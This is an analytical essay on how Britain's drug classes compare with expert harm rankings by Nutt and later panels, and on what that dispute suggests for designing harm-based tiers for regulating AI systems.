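# Ranking AI systems by harm: what the dispute over Britain's drug classes shows

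## The drug classes, Nutt's complaint and the tiers used for AI

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 is Britain's main law on the non-medical use of drugs. It puts each drug it controls into class A, B or C, and the class sets the longest prison sentence a court can pass. Ministers have defended the classes as a ranking by harm. David Nutt, a psychiatrist, chaired the government's advisory council on drugs until his removal in 2009. He and his colleagues have argued that the classes bear almost no relation to the harm each drug does, and they built a scoring method to show it.

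Laws and company policies now sort AI systems into tiers similar to the drug classes. Higher tiers bring heavier duties, such as testing, reporting or tighter security. If experts can score drugs by harm and compare the scores with the law, perhaps they can do the same for AI. But the drug researchers did not have AI in mind, and people who design AI tiers tend to model them on nuclear power and aviation. Most parallels between drug classes and AI tiers are therefore inferences, and some do not hold.

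### The Act and the council that advises on it

James Callaghan, then Home Secretary, introduced the drugs bill in the House of Commons on 25 March 1970. According to Hansard (1970), the official record of debates, he promised to divide drugs "according to their accepted dangers and harmfulness in the light of current knowledge", and to move them between classes as knowledge changed. After an election, the next Home Secretary, Reginald Maudling, brought back what he called a "virtually identical" bill that July, as Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Bill* records. Wood-Blake (2026), in an essay for the Society for the Study of Addiction, traces the resulting Act to international treaties as well as to worries at home.

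The government's page *Drugs penalties* gives these examples and maximum prison terms as of 2026. A court can add an unlimited fine, or impose one instead.

| Class | Examples | Possession | Supply or production |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | heroin, cocaine, ecstasy (MDMA), LSD, magic mushrooms | 7 years | life |
| B | cannabis, amphetamines, ketamine, barbiturates | 5 years | 14 years |
| C | benzodiazepines such as diazepam, anabolic steroids, khat, nitrous oxide | 2 years (none for steroids kept for personal use) | 14 years |

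Ministers can also ban a new drug for one year while they decide where it belongs. The maximum terms for possession have not changed since the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, but those for dealing have risen. In 1971, possession with intent to supply carried up to 14 years in Classes A and B and five in Class C. The maximum is now the same for Classes B and C.

Callaghan's department made the first lists by taking the drugs already controlled under Acts of 1964 and 1965 and putting them in what it thought was the right order. It relied partly on the World Health Organization's expert committee and did no fresh study of harm. The maximum sentence for possessing LSD rose from two years to seven, while that for cannabis fell from ten years to five. Even on the day the bill was introduced, a drug's legal category did not always match its danger. Callaghan had just told the House that injecting barbiturates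 was a greater hazard to health than heroin, but he left them off the list because doctors prescribed them widely, which made control difficult, and because he wanted expert advice first.

Section 2 of the Act defines a Class A drug as any substance listed in Part I of a schedule, and Class B and C drugs as those listed in Parts II and III. Callaghan promised in his speech to rank drugs by harm, but the section contains no test of harm that a drug must pass to enter a class.

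The Act does provide a source of advice, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD). Section 1 requires the council to monitor drugs whose misuse is having, or seems capable of having, harmful effects serious enough to make a social problem. It must advise ministers on what to do about them, which can include treatment, education and research as well as restricting supply. A Home Secretary who wants to add, remove or move a drug must either consult the council or act on its recommendation, and both Houses of Parliament must then approve the order. Ministers who consult the council are free to reject its advice. The ACMD still does this work, with the Home Office as its sponsor, and published an updated assessment of the harms of ketamine in January 2026.

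### Nutt's complaint

Nutt argues that the classes fail at the job Callaghan gave them. In *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs*, Nutt, King and colleagues (2007) asked experts to rate 20 substances and compared the ratings with the law. Three of the eight most harmful substances were in Class A, and so were three of the eight least harmful. In *Drug harms in the UK*, a later exercise, Nutt, King and Phillips (2010) found a correlation of 0.04 between harm and class, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The 2007 experts also rated alcohol and tobacco above LSD and ecstasy, but Britain controls alcohol and tobacco through taxes, rules on sale and age limits rather than through the Act. Nutt (2009) called this an "artificial separation" in *Estimating drug harms*. The Home Office had already conceded in *The Government Reply to the Fifth Report* (2006)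 that the line between legal and illegal substances rests "in large part on historical and cultural precedents", but said that most people who drink do so responsibly and would not accept a scheme that classed alcohol with illegal drugs. In 1970, before the Act passed, a group of MPs tried to block the bill because it left out tobacco, which they said killed some 75,000 people a year.

In response, the Home Office maintained that harm to individuals and society was the "predominant and defining" factor in every classification, and that three broad bands give the public and the courts clearer distinctions than a finer scale would. It said ministers also weigh other things, including public opinion, historical precedent and the experience of other countries. This defence has merit, because a sentencing scheme needs a few stable categories, and a minister may have good reasons that no harm score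 captures for choosing a class. Nutt and colleagues themselves accept that harm is not the only basis of the classes. But Wood-Blake points out that a class meant to measure harm, deter users and reassure the public all at once may do none of these coherently. A reader who sees "Class A" cannot tell which of these purposes explains the drug's classification.

A correlation near zero shows only that the legal classes don't match the experts' scores. Whether the scores are right depends a great deal on what the experts meant by harm.

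### Hazard, harm and expected harm

In their 2007 study, the drug researchers used "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. By 2010 they had dropped "risk", because people interpreted it differently and the raters might not all have been answering the same question. The same confusion could easily arise with AI, where most of the worry is about things that have not happened yet.

A *hazard* is the damage a drug or an AI system could do in the wrong conditions, whether or not it ever has. *Harm* is damage that has occurred or, in an estimate, would occur. Heroin can stop a person's breathing, and that hazard is the same in a locked hospital pharmacy as on the street, but heroin on the street causes more deaths. Similarly, an AI model's ability to find exploitable flaws in software is a hazard even if nobody has used it in an attack. Harm occurs when, for example, someone uses it to attack a hospital,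 which then cannot open its patients' records.

*Expected harm* connects the two. It is the sum of every possible harm, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing the flaw-finding model brings a 1% chance of an attack that costs £1 billion and a 50% chance of minor frauds that cost £4 million in total. The expected harm is £10 million plus £2 million, or £12 million. Most of that sum comes from an event that will probably never occur. Anyone who judged the model only by the damage it had actually caused would, 99 times out of 100, see losses of £4 million or nothing, and might conclude that it was nearly harmless. This is less of a problem with heroin, because so many people have used it for so long that past deaths are a fair guide to future ones.

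Which drug is worse also depends on whether the law is meant to track *harm per use* (the damage from one dose, one user or one session) or *total harm* (the damage summed over everyone affected). Teaching slides from Imperial College London, which draw on a 2008 ACMD report, put heroin at 20,000 deaths per million users, against 50 for MDMA and 5 for cannabis. On those figures, cannabis would need 4,000 times as many users as heroin to kill as many people. Tobacco is much less likely than heroin to kill anyone on a given day. Yet tobacco and alcohol together accounted for about 90% of drug-related deaths in Britain, according to Nutt and colleagues, because so many people used them for so many years.

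AI systems can also rank differently on harm per use and total harm. If only a few hundred vetted security researchers have access to the flaw-finding model, it could do great damage in a single session and still do very little in total. A general chat service is less dangerous per conversation, but if it handles a billion conversations a day and one in every million produces a seriously harmful answer, that makes a thousand such answers a day.

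### What a tier applies to, and four ways of setting one

Drug law fairly clearly classifies substances, but a ranking of AI could classify either models or systems. A *model* is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. A *system* is what somebody builds around a model, including its instructions, the tools it can operate, the filters on its answers and the checks on who may use it. One model can be part of thousands of systems. It might answer questions about train times in one and run programs on a company's servers in another, with nobody watching each step. The model has the same abilities in both, but it has more opportunity to do damage in the second.

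Drug law has a rough counterpart in amphetamine, which Callaghan's bill put in Class A when it was prepared for injection and in Class B otherwise. The Home Office later explained that the difference rested solely on infections spread through shared needles. It is unusual for the same drug to be classed differently depending on how it reaches the user, but for AI this is the normal case.

Regulators and companies have so far used four bases for AI tiers. The first to become law on a large scale was use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, places duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that ranks job applicants, and places very few duties on spam filters. The Act assigns these tiers to systems. Use also matters in British drug law, because a doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug that is illegal to sell on the street,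 but it does not decide the drug's class.

Training compute is a much cruder basis for tiers, and it applies to models. It is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, starts at 10^26, ten times higher. This measure is practical because a developer can work out the number before training begins. The laws use it as a stand-in for hazard and harm, which it doesn't measure, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

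Developers' own safety frameworks come closer to measuring the hazard, because they set tiers by what a model can do in tests. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" level for biology. A model reached it if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and OpenAI then required safeguards before release. Such a threshold is based on *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it. A test might compare people who have the model with people who have only internet search.

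Nobody has yet put the fourth basis, expected harm, into law. Caputo, Campos and colleagues make the fullest case for it in *Risk Tiers* (2025), a memo that grew out of a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They want developers to trace the path from a model's characteristics to a hazard, then to a hazardous situation, and finally to harm, and to quantify the likelihood and severity where they can. That requires knowing about both the system and the people who might misuse it. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues would use detailed scenarios instead, and where scenarios also fail, tested capability.

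Caputo and colleagues illustrate the idea with percentages. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. If *m* is how bad the minor harm is and *S* is how bad the serious one is, a single cut-off on expected harm fits those judgments only if 0.85*m* is less than 0.05*S* and 0.01*S* is less than 0.95*m*. The serious harm must therefore be more than 17 and less than 95 times as bad as the minor one. Somebody has to choose that ratio, because testing the model can't determine it. Nutt's panels faced much the same problem when they had to decide how a death compares with a broken family.

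The comparison with drugs therefore raises three questions. What would anyone have to measure to place an AI system by harm, given that the harm depends on its users and safeguards as well as on the model? Can they measure it before release, when there are no death certificates or hospital records to check an estimate against? And do the AI tiers already in law show the mismatch that Nutt found in the drug classes, with heavy duties on some systems that do little damage and light duties on others that do a lot?

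## Expert panels that score drugs by harm

Nutt and his colleagues had no instrument that could measure harm, so they based both of their rankings, from 2007 and 2010, on expert judgement. Researchers have since repeated the 2010 exercise in the European Union, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Canada, and every panel except the American one ranked alcohol as the most harmful drug. The arithmetic is simple enough to redo from the published scores. It is worth redoing because the most striking result, the lack of a link between a drug's harm and its legal class, depends heavily on how one converts the classes into numbers.

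### The 2007 ratings

In 2007 Nutt and colleagues divided harm into nine parameters, three each for physical harm, dependence and social harm. The physical parameters were acute harm, chronic harm and harm from injecting. The dependence parameters were how much pleasure a drug gives, psychological dependence and physical dependence. The social parameters were intoxication, health-care costs and all other social harms. Raters scored each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on each parameter, and the drug's overall score was the simple average.

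Two groups did the rating. First, 29 of the 77 addiction psychiatrists approached filled in a questionnaire on 14 substances. A more mixed group, which included chemists, pharmacologists and people from the police and the law, then rated those 14 and six more over four meetings, with eight to 16 people scoring at each. This group used a Delphi procedure, in which members scored alone, looked at all the scores together, discussed the reasons for the outliers, and could then change their own scores. Heroin scored highest, at about 2.8, and khat lowest, at 0.8. The psychiatrists' averages were similar.

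Simple averaging could hide a drug's worst harms. Tobacco scored 2.9 for chronic physical harm, the highest of any drug. But it scored only 0.9 for acute harm and 0 for injecting, so its average for physical harm was 1.24, below anabolic steroids at 1.45. Nutt and colleagues recognised the problem and gave the more extreme example of MPTP, a contaminant of some illicit drugs. A single dose can cause a severe form of Parkinson's disease, but an average over nine parameters would make MPTP look fairly mild.

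Nutt and colleagues also conceded that the nine parameters probably overlapped, that the raters had scored crack and powder cocaine as one drug, and that the score for cannabis may have included some of the harm of the tobacco people smoke with it. They compared alcohol and tobacco with the other drugs despite warning that this could not be done directly, because the legality of alcohol and tobacco affects their harms, especially by making them easier to get.

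The scores fell fairly smoothly from heroin to khat, with only a small step in the middle, between buprenorphine and cannabis, so they also did not show where one class should end and the next begin. Nutt and colleagues suggested that, if Britain kept three classes, Class A might contain alcohol and everything above it, and Class C might contain cannabis and everything below it. Somebody else could have drawn the lines elsewhere with equal justification. Whoever used a harm score to sort AI systems into tiers would face the same choice about where to draw the lines.

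### How the 2010 panel built its scores

The second exercise used multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA), which planners had already applied to problems such as the disposal of nuclear waste. A panel scores the options on several criteria, decides how much each criterion matters, and adds up the weighted scores. In 2009 members of the ACMD chose 16 criteria for drugs. In June 2010 the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs met for a day with two outside specialists in legal highs to score the drugs. Nutt had founded this committee, as *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* records. Lawrence Phillips, a specialist in decision analysis at the London School of Economics, helped run the study and analysed the data.

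The panel scored the drugs on one criterion at a time. Members agreed which of the 20 drugs was worst on that criterion and gave it 100, with 0 meaning no harm. They then scored the others in proportion, so a score of 50 was supposed to mean half as harmful as the worst drug. They discussed the scores openly and often changed them. With 20 drugs and 16 criteria, they had 320 scores to settle. An eight-hour day allows a minute and a half for each, with no time left to discuss weights.

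The panel needs weights because the worst drug on every criterion scores 100, however serious or trivial that kind of harm is. A score of 100 for environmental damage may represent much less harm than a score of 100 for crime. In *swing weighting*, the panel considers the swing from no harm to the harm done by the worst drug on a criterion. It judges how big that swing is and how much it matters, then compares it with the swing on another criterion.

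Among the physical harms to users, for example, the panel thought the step was largest for deaths from related causes, such as lung cancer, suicide and road accidents, and set it at 100. It judged the step for deaths from the drug itself to be 80% as large. The panel did this within each cluster of criteria and then compared the clusters with one another. A computer program scaled all the weights to add up to 100.

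| Harm to users | Weight | Harm to others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from the drug itself | 5.1 | Economic cost | 12.8 |
| Death from related causes | 6.4 | Injury | 11.5 |
| Physical damage from the drug itself | 4.1 | Crime | 10.2 |
| Physical damage from related causes | 4.1 | Family breakdown, neglect and hardship | 8.9 |
| Dependence | 5.7 | Local environmental damage | 3.8 |
| Mental impairment from the drug itself | 5.7 | Damage in other countries | 3.8 |
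| Mental impairment from related causes | 5.7 | Decline of the community | 3.2 |
| Loss of job, home, income or liberty | 4.5 | | |
| Loss of relationships | 4.5 | | |
| All harm to users | 45.8 | All harm to others | 54.2 |

The two kinds of death together carry a weight of 11.5, less than economic cost does alone. This looks shocking, but it does not mean that the panel put money before lives in general. It was comparing the national bill for the costliest drug on the list with the deadliness of the most lethal drugs on the list. A different list of drugs could have called for different weights. (Critics object that such comparisons mix harm per use with total harm.)

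If *s*₁ to *s*₁₆ are a drug's scores, and *w*₁ to *w*₁₆ are the weights written as fractions that add up to 1, then the drug's overall harm score is

*H* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*s*₁₆

The panel gave crack cocaine 80 out of 100 for crime. Crime has a weight of 0.102, so it adds about 8 points (0.102 × 80) to crack's overall score. The nine criteria for harm to users contribute 37 points and the seven for harm to others contribute 17, for a total of 54. Dividing each subtotal by the combined weight of its criteria gives crack a weighted average score of about 80 out of 100 for harm to users (37 ÷ 0.46) and about 31 for harm to others (17 ÷ 0.54).

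Alcohol came first with 72 points, 46 of them for harm to others. Heroin followed with 55, crack with 54, methamphetamine with 33, cocaine with 27 and tobacco with 26. The remaining drugs scored lower, down to 6 for magic mushrooms. The range was much wider than in 2007, when the top drug scored only about three times as much as the bottom one. Nutt and colleagues put this down mainly to the 0 to 100 scales, because a rater whose scale stops at 3 cannot record that one drug is ten times worse than another.

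### Checks on the scores and the weights

Nutt and colleagues checked some of the scores against outside data. For 12 substances, the scores for death from the drug itself correlated at 0.66 with published safety ratios, which compare a lethal dose with a usual one. That agreement is only moderate, given that the panel had defined the criterion as this same ratio. Agreement with British death records was much closer, at 0.98 or 0.99 depending on whether other drugs also appeared on the death certificate. The scores for dependence correlated at 0.95 with a large American survey of how many users become dependent.

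The two highest figures each rest on just five drugs, and with so few, a single extreme case such as heroin can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Leslie King, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had also co-written the index of drug deaths used in the check, so the panel may well have had those figures in mind when it scored. The checks also covered only two criteria, which together carry 10.8 of the 100 points of weight. Economic cost, injury and crime carry 34.5, and Nutt and colleagues had no comparable data for those. They acknowledged that data are missing for many of the criteria and said that expert judgement was the best they could offer. This defence is reasonable, because leaving out crime for lack of good measurements would give it a weight of zero, which is surely further from the truth than the panel's guess.

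The weights express how much people care about different harms, so data cannot settle them. But one can change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. Heroin would overtake alcohol only if the weight on either kind of death rose by more than 15 points. Tobacco would come first only if the weight on physical damage from the drug itself rose from about 4 to more than 70. Crack would come first if harm to users counted for nearly 70% of the total instead of 46%.

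The part-scores confirm the last of these. Before weighting, alcohol scores about 57 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, while crack scores 80 and 31. If *w* is the weight on harm to users, the two drugs tie when 57*w* + 85(1 − *w*) = 80*w* + 31(1 − *w*), so *w* is about 0.7. Someone who gave harm to users more than about 2.3 times the weight of harm to others would therefore call crack the worst drug in Britain, even if they accepted all the panel's scores.

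Alcohol's first place is fairly secure, but the order in the middle of the list is much less so. Benzodiazepines, ketamine, methadone and mephedrone all scored between 13 and 15, and modest changes to a few scores could put them in almost any order. This matters little to a government that only wants to know which drugs deserve most attention, but if the boundary between two classes falls at 14, those changes could move a drug from one class to the other.

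### The same method in other countries

The largest repetition brought together 40 experts from 21 EU member states to score the same 20 drugs on the same 16 criteria. The results, published in 2015, were nearly identical to the British scores, with a correlation of 0.99. Alcohol scored 72, heroin 55 and crack 50.

Agreement that close is a little suspicious. The European experts gave exactly the British score in 293 of the 320 cases. Some matches are to be expected, because the worst drug on a criterion always scores 100 and many drugs do no harm on some criteria, so score 0. The organisers said they had not briefed the panel on the British scores beforehand, although two of its members had taken part in the British meeting and Nutt and Phillips explained the method. Still, people scoring independently from 0 to 100 do not normally give the same number more than nine times out of ten. The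 correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that a new group would reach the same view.

One of the few differences was in crack's score for crime, which was 80 from the British panel and 20 from the European panel. The Europeans also cut the weight on crime from 10.2 to 2.9, because they judged the damage alcohol does to families to be four times as bad as the crime connected with heroin. The British panel had judged the worst drug's effect on crime to be slightly worse than the worst drug's effect on families. Crime therefore contributed about 8 points to crack's British score and less than 1 to its European score, but the total fell only from 54 to 50. With 16 criteria, even a large disagreement about one of them tends to have little effect on the total. The totals are therefore stable even when the experts disagree about particular harms.

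*The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) used a panel of 25 experts, including a magistrate, a police officer and specialists in homelessness and Aboriginal health. Alcohol again came first, with a score of 77, followed by crystal methamphetamine with 66. The panel scored harm to users for a single average user. When Bonomo and colleagues multiplied those scores by the share of Australians who used each drug, cannabis rose from 13th place to fourth, and fentanyls, which few Australians then used, fell from near the top to 17th.

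The New Zealand panel added two criteria, spiritual damage and harm passed between generations. According to the University of Otago's *Alcohol causes more harm than meth and other illegal drugs*, alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug there too, ahead of methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids and tobacco.

Two panels reported in 2026. For one of them, *Drug harms in Canada*, Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026) asked their experts to take the number of users into account on every criterion. Alcohol scored 79, and tobacco rose to second place with 45, ahead of illicit opioids with 33. The order of the top six matched a separate Canadian estimate of what each drug costs the country in health care, lost work and policing. This is a better outside check than any in the British study because it tests the overall ranking, though the experts may well have known the estimate. The lower places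 depended on less reliable numbers. Some members thought the panel had underestimated how many Canadians use methamphetamine, and a higher figure would have moved it above cocaine.

The American panel was the only one that did not rank alcohol first. Over two days in 2024, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria (Broman, 2026). They put fentanyl first with 90, then methamphetamine with 84, crack with 83, heroin with 82 and alcohol with 73. Fentanyl stayed first even when deaths from the drug itself were given no weight. The difference from the other countries is plausible, given how many Americans fentanyl has killed and that the British list did not include it. The American scores still had a correlation of 0.87 with the British ones for the drugs that both panels rated.

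Broman takes such correlations, which range from 0.72 with New Zealand to 0.89 with Australia, as evidence that the findings are valid, since the findings now rest on the judgement of more than 100 experts. But the panels share a method and several people, so the argument is not as strong as it would be if they had worked independently. Nutt was an author of the studies from Europe, Australia and Canada, and helped run the Australian meeting. Phillips ran the meetings in Canada and the United States. Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, note that one senior author was involved in both British studies and in those from the EU, Australia and New Zealand. They think this probably made the results more alike.

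A facilitator can influence what the scores mean without scoring any drugs. At the American meeting, some experts wanted to separate the severity of harm to a user from the number of users. Phillips told them that earlier panels had combined the two, and the American panel did the same, although the Australian panel had left the number of users out of this part of its main ranking. Phillips also advised the experts to settle on the median whenever their scores were within five points either way of one another, because in his experience such differences do not change the overall result. He received $10,000 for running the meeting, analysing the scores and writing the first draft of the results. None of this is improper, and Broman discloses all of it, but six panels run this way provide less evidence than six independent opinions would.

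Rankings made with other methods still agree, but less closely. The 2010 scores correlated at 0.70 with Nutt's own 2007 ratings, and at 0.80 or 0.84 with those of a Dutch panel that used a four-point scale. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* reports a survey of 101 specialists at German hospitals, whose ranking correlated at 0.73 with the European one. The Germans considered alcohol, nicotine and cannabis less harmful than the European panel had, and magic mushrooms and ecstasy more harmful. The 110 Swedish medical students whom Näslund and colleagues surveyed agreed with the experts that heroin, crack and fentanyl are among the worst drugs for the user. The students chose snus (a smokeless tobacco), laughing gas and cannabis as the least harmful, whereas the expert panels tend to choose LSD and magic mushrooms.

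Heroin and crack seem to do a great deal of harm by any reasonable method of scoring. Judgments about how mild psychedelics are, and whether alcohol belongs above heroin, vary more with who is asked and how. The comparison with the law depends on where psychedelics and alcohol rank.

### Turning the law into a number

To calculate a correlation between harm and legal class, a researcher has to give each class a number. Nutt and colleagues did not print the numbers they used to get their figure of 0.04. If Class A counts as 3, B as 2, C as 1 and uncontrolled substances as 0, the rounded scores give a correlation of 0.03, so they probably used similar numbers. The table shows the 20 drugs by their legal status in 2010, before ministers moved ketamine to Class B and put khat in Class C.

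| Status in 2010 | Drugs and harm scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | heroin 55, crack 54, methamphetamine 33, cocaine 27, methadone 14, ecstasy 9, LSD 7, magic mushrooms 6 | 26 |
| Class B | amphetamine 23, cannabis 20, mephedrone 13 | 19 |
| Class C | GHB 19, benzodiazepines 15, ketamine 15, anabolic steroids 10, buprenorphine 7 | 13 |
| Not controlled | alcohol 72, tobacco 26, butane 11, khat 9 | 30 |

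The averages fall from Class A to B to C, as Callaghan promised. The correlation is only 0.03 because of the bottom row, above all alcohol, which has the highest harm score and the lowest legal score. Removing alcohol raises the correlation to 0.35. Removing tobacco as well raises it to 0.43, and for the 16 controlled drugs alone it is 0.37.

These correlations are modest, come from a small number of drugs, and do not justify the classes. Class A contains the two most harmful illegal drugs on the list, but also the least harmful one. Still, Nutt and colleagues' phrase "effectively no relation" is too strong for the classes themselves. The figure of 0.04 reflects two separate complaints: that Parliament left alcohol out of the Act, and that ministers put several fairly mild drugs in Class A. A defender of the Act could accept the second complaint and reject the first, arguing that the classes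 were only meant to rank the drugs that the Act controls.

Two correlations with the same sign can also mean opposite things if the studies number the drug classes differently. In 2007 Nutt and colleagues reported a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the drugs, of −0.26 between harm and British class. Broman also found −0.26 between harm and the American schedules. Nutt and colleagues seem to have numbered the classes with Class A, the strictest, as 1. If Class A has the highest number instead, the correlation becomes about +0.25, so the more harmful drugs tended slightly to be in stricter classes. The American study gives stricter schedules higher numbers, so its negative correlation means that the more harmful drugs tended slightly to face looser controls.

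Broman gave drugs in Schedule I, the strictest, 5 points, those in Schedule II 4 points, and so on down to 0 for drugs in no schedule. Alcohol, tobacco and e-cigarettes all got 0. But a 0 does not necessarily mean that Congress considered a drug safer than every scheduled one. Other laws regulate alcohol, for example.

The American correlation is negative because of the psychedelics and MDMA (ecstasy), not the zeros for the legal products. Removing the three legal products hardly changes it, from −0.26 to −0.28. MDMA, ayahuasca, LSD and magic mushrooms are all in Schedule I, but the panel scored them between 3 and 16. Removing these four as well gives a correlation of +0.47 for the remaining 12 drugs. At least three of the 17 experts worked at centres for psychedelic research, which might make a reader wary of such low scores. However, the earlier panels from Britain, the EU, Australia and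 New Zealand had also put hallucinogens among the least harmful drugs.

A better explanation for the mismatch is that the American schedules do not rank drugs by harm alone. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, a drug's schedule also depends on whether it has an accepted medical use. Schedules I and II are both for drugs with a high potential for abuse, and the main difference is that drugs in Schedule II have some accepted medical use. Doctors use fentanyl for pain, so it is in Schedule II, one step below LSD. If Schedules I and II are given the same number, the correlation for all 19 drugs goes from −0.26 to +0.05. The correlation is still negligible, but it no longer suggests that American law treats the worst drugs most leniently.

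The panels scored only harm. Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that drugs also have benefits and that they had left out prescribed use. They also acknowledged that some of the harm comes from the law itself, since a criminal record counts as a loss to the user and the cost of police and prisons counts towards economic cost. The American panel made legal consequences a separate criterion. Counting legal harms should raise the correlation between harm scores and legal class, because a strict classification adds to a drug's harm score. A low correlation is therefore slightly stronger evidence against the law than it appears.

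Anyone who compares AI tiers with measured harm will have to make the same choices before calculating anything. They could count a system that falls below every threshold as zero, as alcohol was counted, or leave it out. If a tier also depends on a system's benefits or how easy it is to regulate, a low correlation with harm may only reflect those other factors.

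## Objections to ranking drugs on one harm scale

Even if every panel agreed on the scores, a government might learn little from them about which drugs to ban. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) made this case in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, soon after the 2010 British scores appeared. These drug policy researchers don't defend the existing laws, which they think owe a good deal to moral panic, racial prejudice and ignorance, and they accept that scientific evidence should inform policy. But they deny that one number per drug could ever be enough to classify it. A later panel could fix the problems they raise with how the British panel calculated its scores, but their other objections would apply to any single score, however carefully calculated.

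### Harm per user and total harm in one score

Caulkins and colleagues object that the 2010 panel added together harm per use and total harm, although the two can rank substances in opposite orders. Cyanide is far more dangerous to swallow than alcohol, but alcohol does far more damage to a country. The panel scored harm to users per person, and harm to others mostly across the whole population.

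Their example is tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties. Tobacco scored 26 overall and GHB 19, which on the panel's scale should mean that tobacco does about a third more harm. But Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, or 170 smokers for every GHB user. The panel judged the two drugs equally harmful to the user, at 37 out of 100, so each received 17 points toward its total (0.46 × 37). The number of smokers could raise tobacco's total only through harm to others, where tobacco scored 17 out of 100 and GHB 2. If the panel had multiplied harm to users by the number of users, tobacco would have scored 170 times as high as GHB on that part.

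Nutt and colleagues wrote openly about this mixing: their criteria for harm to users show the extent of individual harm, while most of their criteria for harm to others take indirect account of the number of users. But readers can easily miss this in a chart with one bar per drug. Judging by what he later told the American panel, Phillips himself may have understood the scores differently.

The later Canadian panel answered this objection by taking the number of users into account on every criterion. Tobacco ranked second there, compared with sixth in Britain. Caulkins and colleagues would expect that rise, although the two countries differ in other ways too. Alcohol still ranked first, so its position doesn't seem to depend on counting users on only some criteria. By 2010, the Dutch panel had instead given each drug one score for harm to individuals and another for harm to the population.

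### How harm depends on the law

A harder problem is that users choose between drugs, but governments choose between policies. A minister never has to decide whether cocaine is worse than amphetamine. The decision is whether to move cocaine to another class, and for that the minister needs to know how much harm cocaine would do after the move. If *T*(now) is a drug's total harm under the present law and *T*(new) is its total harm under a different one, the decision depends on

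*T*(new) − *T*(now)

and the panels estimated, at best, only *T*(now).

Someone can accept that alcohol is the most harmful drug in Britain and still oppose banning it. Caulkins and colleagues say that if a genie offered to remove all the harm from one drug, alcohol might well be the one to pick. But a ban would leave much of the drinking in place and add new harms, such as the gang violence that followed Prohibition in the United States.

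The same reasoning can defend a strict law against a drug that looks mild. Governments ban drugs to reduce their use, so a banned drug may do little total harm because the ban works. It is also much easier to keep a ban on a drug that few people take, such as LSD, than to impose one on tens of millions of drinkers. But the effect of bans on drug use does not explain the low scores for psychedelics. LSD scored 7 overall. Even if all 7 points came from harm to users, its average score on those criteria would be only about 15 out of 100. The panel was supposed to score those criteria per person, so a ban that reduces the number of users should not lower the scores.

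The best ranking of drugs can change depending on which policy is being considered. Caulkins and colleagues think that if the aim is to reduce violence in Mexico, legalising cocaine in the United States would do more than legalising marijuana, because it would take a larger trade away from traffickers. They think the order would reverse if the United States only stopped punishing users. Marijuana users might grow their own, but demand for cocaine would rise and criminals would still supply all of it.

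Some of the harm in *T*(now) comes from the law itself, and criminal records and the cost of prisons are only part of it. In the 2010 exercise, physical damage included damage from substances that dealers mix into a drug, and environmental damage included toxic waste from amphetamine factories. Small, crude laboratories cause much of the pollution from methamphetamine, and Caulkins and colleagues expect that this pollution would disappear if the drug were legal. Lawrence and Pozen add in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (2026) that prohibition leads people to take less safe versions of a drug in less safe places. Some people have died the first time they took heroin, while others with clean equipment and a clean supply have used it for 20 or 30 years with few harms.

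In a commentary for TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, one critic of Nutt's ranking went further and argued that harms cannot validly be attributed to drugs alone, without regard to their users, doses and legal conditions. That seems too strong if it means that nobody can estimate harm at all. Researchers can estimate it under specified conditions, such as those of heroin use in Britain in 2010. Nutt and colleagues did roughly this, and warned that their results might not hold in countries with very different laws. They also said that an ideal model would separate the harms of drug use from those of drug control. The American panel took a small step in that direction by using a separate criterion for legal consequences, but this cannot remove the law's effects on purity, price and crime, so most of the objection stands.

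Drugs are also linked to one another. With the 2010 scores, any cut-off between 27 and 54 would ban crack and allow powder cocaine, which is easy to turn into crack. British law puts both in Class A, which makes more sense given this link than it would if one only compared cocaine's 27 points with heroin's 55. Caulkins and colleagues argue that if people usually take mephedrone with alcohol, its score should reflect the combination. A change in the price of one drug can also alter demand for another. Nutt and colleagues left combined use for a future model, and the later panels have continued to score drugs one at a time.

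Caulkins and colleagues conclude that a weak relation between a drug's harm and how strictly it is controlled is not, by itself, evidence of bad policy. This limits what Nutt's correlations can show, but they still test the Home Office's statement that harm was the predominant factor in every classification. If the correlations are low, ministers need another explanation for the classes, even though the scores can't show which class would be best for any drug.

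A panel can score policies instead of drugs. In 2018 a team that included Phillips did so for alcohol and cannabis, comparing a free market, state control, decriminalisation and prohibition on 27 criteria. State control came first for both drugs. This approach answers the objection about the unit of comparison, but it requires experts to predict what each policy would do.

### Whose values count

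Caulkins and colleagues argue that the 2010 panel made a value judgment when it gave one kind of death 80% of the weight of another, and that the public can't simply hand such judgments to scientists whose values may differ from its own. Lawrence and Pozen call the wider difficulty the "pluralism problem". Experts may be able to predict some of a drug's risks for some users, but no field of expertise can determine how much pleasure justifies a given risk, or how far the state should protect people from themselves.

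Nutt and colleagues agreed that weights are judgments, but thought experts working towards consensus were the best group to set them. They also planned to try other groups, including members of the public.

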